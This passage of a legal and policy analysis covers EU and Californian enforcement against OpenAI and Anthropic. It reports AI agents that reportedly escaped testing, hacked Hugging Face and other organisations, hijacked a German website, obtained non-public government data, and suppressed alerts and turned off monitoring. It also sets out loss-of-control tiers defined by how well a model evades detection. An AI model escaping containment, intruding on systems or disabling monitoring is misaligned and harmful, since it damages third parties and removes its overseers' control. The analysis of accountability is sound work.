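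Incident reports also cover some social harms, such as discrimination that breaks EU law. They are less useful for gradual change, because a company must give an incident's start and end dates and identify its victims. That would be very hard for a ten-year decline in voters' influence.

### OpenAI's framework compared with the code

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must give the AI Office, so the full version given to the AI Office may contain details that the public cannot see.

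| Subject | What the code requires | What OpenAI's public text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four specified risks, plus any others the company identifies | The four specified risks |
| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers for each specified risk | Three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation |
| Safeguards | An outline of what each tier calls for | A general promise to match safeguards to a model's abilities |
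| Forecasts | When the company expects to exceed its highest tier so far | None |
| Six-monthly updates | Required for the most capable models unless, for example, the model has not changed | A decision on whether to update, with none needed if abilities have not "materially" changed |
| Outside experts | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Incident reports | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | "Within the required deadlines" |
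| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable body | The board of OpenAI Ireland, which is legally responsible for OpenAI's models in the EU |

Some of these gaps are normal in a summary. The changes in wording are harder to explain that way, because replacing "will" with "may" does not shorten the text. The changes do not affect OpenAI's duties under the Act, but someone who read only the public document would think outside evaluation was optional.

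The gap on manipulation is the most important for long-term societal effects. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still developing a way to assess the risk. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for this one. The code requires such an estimate for every risk a company identifies, and lets companies omit tiers only for risks outside the four it specifies. OpenAI therefore appears to fall short of the code unless its full framework contains tiers for manipulation. OpenAI prefers to monitor this risk after release, but the code also requires companies to assess it beforehand.

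OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are more developed, although it calls most of them exploratory too:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but does not approach expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow situations where a tester has strongly prompted it to.
- **Tier 2:** The model has roughly the impact of an expert human on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
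- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control, or rule this out.

Each tier combines skill with stealth, so it is unclear where a model belongs if it works as well as an expert but monitors usually catch it. An escape alone does not show that a model has the stealth for Tier 2, because a model can also escape because nobody is watching, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. A framework that judges danger partly by how well a model hides could underrate a model that does damage openly.

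### The Commission's powers and the size of a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

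The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. For a large company the percentage is what counts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum would be:

$403 billion × 0.03 = about $12.1 billion

A real fine could be much smaller than the $12.1 billion maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. But even a hundredth of that maximum would be $121 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

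The AI Office intends to talk to companies before fining them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a developer can be fined for ignoring a formal request for information or giving a misleading answer, with the same maximum fine for either.

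Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. METR needed eleven weeks to study one subject at one company, and the AI Office has to supervise many companies on every systemic risk. The office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and employees of AI companies can report violations to it confidentially.

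### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks before disclosing them publicly in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The attacks included the Hugging Face breach and attacks by Claude models on three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

The Commission made its first formal move in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, while others concerned copyright and training data.

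Another incident became public in September. OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that such reports were "not just a tick-box". The spokesperson did not say when OpenAI had sent its report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach, if that deadline applied.

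By November the Commission still lacked complete information about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports her saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing.

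The code's deadlines for reporting incidents have a weakness, because they start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The code requires companies to look for incidents, but a company with poor monitoring could report an attack months late without missing a deadline.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not found that either company had broken the law.

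### Does the law cover internal testing?

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act. As Apollo Research quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before release. Some lawyers conclude that a developer testing an unreleased model has no duties under the Act, even if the test goes badly wrong. The exemption is sensible because researchers could hardly experiment if every prototype had to meet the standards for a finished product. The defence would be much weaker for a model already on the market.

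Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is sensible policy, because a company attacked by an AI agent suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. But it is harder to defend as a reading of Article 2(8), because a model that escapes from a laboratory has still not been released in the ordinary sense.

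It also leaves a gap in timing, because a developer has to assess and contain an agent before it escapes. If the Act applies only afterwards, the Commission could punish a late incident report but would find it harder to punish the careless test that caused the incident. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would address the cause, but it would also extend the law further into the activity that Article 2(8) exempts.

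The Act excludes tests in "real-world conditions" from the exemption, but this phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not closely resemble one. Apollo Research also argues that using a model inside a company can count as putting it into service. That argument could cover agents that do a company's everyday work, but it is less likely to cover a test of a new model's hacking ability.

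OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, which commits them to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI's public summary is narrower, covering models released externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but the code is only a voluntary way to show compliance with it. If a court decided that the Act did not cover internal testing, the code's commitments on it would be hard to enforce.

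## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and other uses of general law

AI companies must obey many laws that were not written for AI. Consumer protection law prohibits misleading the public, securities law prohibits misleading investors, and nuisance law lets a state act against anyone who endangers a community. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance law over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first a state has brought specifically over such attacks. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

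### The two claims

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and leaves room to add up to 100 more.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of these:

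- An **unlawful** practice breaks some other law.
- An **unfair** practice does more harm than its usefulness justifies, under one common test. Courts have used others.
- A **fraudulent** practice is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

The fraud allegation looks the strongest. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. A court can compare that assurance with the company's records. OpenAI has already conceded part of the point. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI can still argue about what its assurances covered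 and whether they would have misled an ordinary reader.

The state also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. If the state relies on anti-hacking laws, it may struggle to prove intent. Those laws usually require someone to have gained access knowingly, and OpenAI could argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

The second claim is public nuisance. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. California must also show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference. The state argues that the damage careless testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society.

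This claim is less certain, because the main victim in July was a single company. California points to what similar agents could do to power grids, hospitals and banks, so the court may have to decide how much a danger to the public counts before most of the public has been harmed. OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state's best answer is probably that a model escaped again in September, after OpenAI had introduced new safeguards.

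### What the state alleges

California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models could break into computer networks and did not behave predictably. OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them when it experiments. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

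The state's case is stronger when it rests on the combination of a model without safeguards, an insecure test environment and poor monitoring, because removing safeguards for a test is not reckless by itself.

OpenAI's own warnings may count against it in the lawsuit. CBS News reports that Bonta pointed to nearly a decade of statements by the company about AI-powered cyberattacks. OpenAI also warned in its Preparedness Framework that a model with strong hacking skills might get past isolation. A voluntary framework can therefore help a state show in court which dangers a company knew about, even if the company kept every promise in it.

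According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, the company had publicly disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), though the two counts may use different definitions.

Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar. International Business Times UK cautions that these are company reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is good evidence that OpenAI had a recurring problem, but it doesn't show how serious most of the incidents were.

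Some of the other incidents clearly mattered. In June an OpenAI agent obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

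### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing a technical report and an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

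Anthropic and Meta have found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. These findings could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry at the time, but they help much less against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the office says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

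### Why the state turned to general law

California's AI statute, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months at the time of the attack. But the caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the accounts by NPR, the Associated Press and CBS News do not mention SB 53. The state could still try to use SB 53 to support its Unfair Competition Law claim, since a breach of SB 53 would be an unlawful practice.

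General law avoids several obstacles the state would face under SB 53. The attack is hard to fit into the statute's categories of incident, and it is unclear whether OpenAI broke its own framework, but the state can bring a nuisance claim without proving either. The Unfair Competition Law also lacks SB 53's exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The drawback is the size of the penalty. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while one violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. With two defendants, the sums work out as follows:

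- If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.
- The state would have to prove 200 violations to reach the maximum for a single breach of SB 53.
- If the court instead counted people whom OpenAI had misled, and there were 100,000 of them, the maximum would be $500 million.

The method of counting could therefore matter more than the amount per violation. Even so, OpenAI could pay $400,000 without noticing.

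### Court orders and profits

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could burden OpenAI far more than a small fine. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI has already adopted versions of both, but it can relax its own rules whenever it likes. It would need a judge's permission to relax a court order and could be held in contempt if it ignored one. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, so an order to keep it running could slow development.

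The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. This could remove the financial incentive to cut corners, but the state would have to connect the profits to the conduct, and safety tests don't directly generate revenue. California might argue that careless testing let OpenAI release products sooner, or that false assurances won it customers, but the resulting profits would be hard to estimate in either case.

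Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could bring "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. A judge can enforce demands for evidence, which gives the state more leverage than it had while waiting for answers to its subpoena. But if the two sides settle before a trial, much of that evidence may never become public.

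### How a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

A company does not have to tell the public that people watch every safety test, but if it does, consumer protection law requires the statement to be true. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that this requirement could apply to a company's public defence of its labour practices, even though the statements were not ordinary advertisements.

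The exact wording matters. Suppose a dangerous model escaped from an unmonitored test at Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example.

| What Larkfield had published | The state's case for deception |
|---|---|
| Our staff watch every safety test around the clock | Strong, because the statement was false |
| From March, our staff will watch every safety test | Weaker, unless Larkfield never meant to do it or let people go on believing it after dropping the plan |
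| We aim to monitor our tests where appropriate | Very weak, because almost any conduct would fit |
| Nothing about monitoring | None, unless silence made something else it said misleading |

Company frameworks contain all of these kinds of sentence, but most of their commitments look like the second or third. System cards, blog posts and interviews tend to contain more statements like the first, so a company may face more legal risk from an executive's description of its safety practices than from the framework itself.

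California has used similar reasoning against companies outside AI. In May 2026 it sued the genetic testing company formerly called 23andMe over a breach that exposed the data of nearly 7 million users. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data* (2026), the state alleges that the company advertised its commitment to security while ignoring numerous warnings.

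### The Federal Trade Commission and other states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban on unfair and deceptive practices nationwide. It began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

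To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. It normally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek large penalties if the company later breaks that order. An order could require Anthropic or OpenAI to have outsiders check their safety practices for years, which would make a voluntary practice mandatory. But Myrow notes that FTC investigations can take years.

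Fifteen states also demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Myrow reports that they told the company to preserve its records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office began its own investigation of OpenAI under the state's deception law with *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026).

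Separately, at least eight states are suing over harm they say ChatGPT has done to users, especially children. Florida's case, filed in June, names Sam Altman personally and includes claims of negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. According to PPC Land (2026), it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, which is four times California's figure.

### Safety statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must also file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement was false or misleadingly incomplete on a point that a reasonable investor would consider important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

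On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its automated research threshold, which brought its safety policy into this system. A misleading statement on that subject could now concern anyone who buys the shares, as well as the regulators, customers and staff it would mainly have concerned before.

The possible damages are much larger than any fine under SB 53. If Anthropic raised the full $64.4 billion and the shares then fell 10% because the filing had hidden a safety problem, buyers in the offering would have lost about $6.4 billion and could sue to recover it. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

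Forecasts and opinions are harder to challenge. When Anthropic tells investors what it expects from its models, it is not liable just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors would have to show that the company did not believe what it wrote, or that its opinion was misleading because it left out facts about the basis for it. Listed companies usually get legal protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but that protection does not cover a company's first public share sale.

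This gives a company good reason to be frank, as Anthropic's filing fairly was about its slowness to recognise acceleration. But securities law only protects investors from being misled, and leaves everyone else exposed to the risks disclosed. A company could sell shares after warning that its models might escape and cause a disaster, without changing how it operates.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

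In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent months reviewing OpenAI's plan to move from nonprofit to for-profit status. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, and the two states could have complicated the plan or perhaps stopped it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). That September, after parents had blamed ChatGPT for their son's suicide, the attorneys general used this position to press OpenAI on safety.

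Bonta later cleared the restructuring and signed a binding agreement with OpenAI. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This secondhand summary of a *Politico* report does not specify whether the committee can stop a release, what happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement, or what OpenAI promised Delaware.

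If the terms are as described, the agreement could be a firmer basis for enforcement than a published framework. California would need to show only that OpenAI had broken the agreement, not that it had misled or harmed anyone, and OpenAI could not change the terms on its own. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked Bonta to examine whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments and whether they provide enough independent oversight. But California got this agreement because OpenAI wanted something from the state, and it has no similar leverage over a developer that never needs its approval.

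### What general law can and cannot reach

States mostly enforce these laws after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, which was quick; the 23andMe case came about three years after the breach. An injunction can prevent the next incident, but a state usually needs an earlier incident to persuade a judge to grant one.

Deception law also gives companies a reason to say less. A lawyer who had read California's complaint might advise a developer to delete every definite statement about its monitoring and stop publishing warnings about its own models. The state learned of the 80 incidents from OpenAI, and other developers may decide not to count incidents if the main result of counting them carefully is a lawsuit.

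SB 53 partly solves this problem in California by requiring large developers to make public disclosures rather than stay silent. If those disclosures are false, the state can also act under deception law, but neither law requires them to be precise.

Bonta's argument for using general law is that it already applies to AI. "All consumer protection laws apply," he told The San Francisco Standard in 2025, along with antitrust and criminal law. These laws can apply even if no legislature foresaw that a test might end with hundreds of agents attacking another company. His office has prepared to use these powers. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) noted in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

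General law also covers some of the slower social harms that the AI statutes leave out. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that children have become addicted to a tool that imitates compassion to collect their data. That claim doesn't require a death toll or a billion-dollar loss, but somebody must have deceived people, treated them unfairly or created a danger, and the harm must be traceable to a defendant. Mass job loss and a gradual loss of human influence over government would rarely meet those conditions, since both could come from products that worked as advertised.

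General law's other advantage over SB 53 is that the defendant does not write the standard. If OpenAI's testing was unreasonably dangerous, the fact that its framework allowed the testing is no defense to the nuisance claim. The disadvantage is uncertainty, because a judge decides what was reasonable after the event, when the danger is easy to see. Neither of the laws California has used specifies how closely a developer must watch its next test, and if the case settles, a judge may never decide the question.
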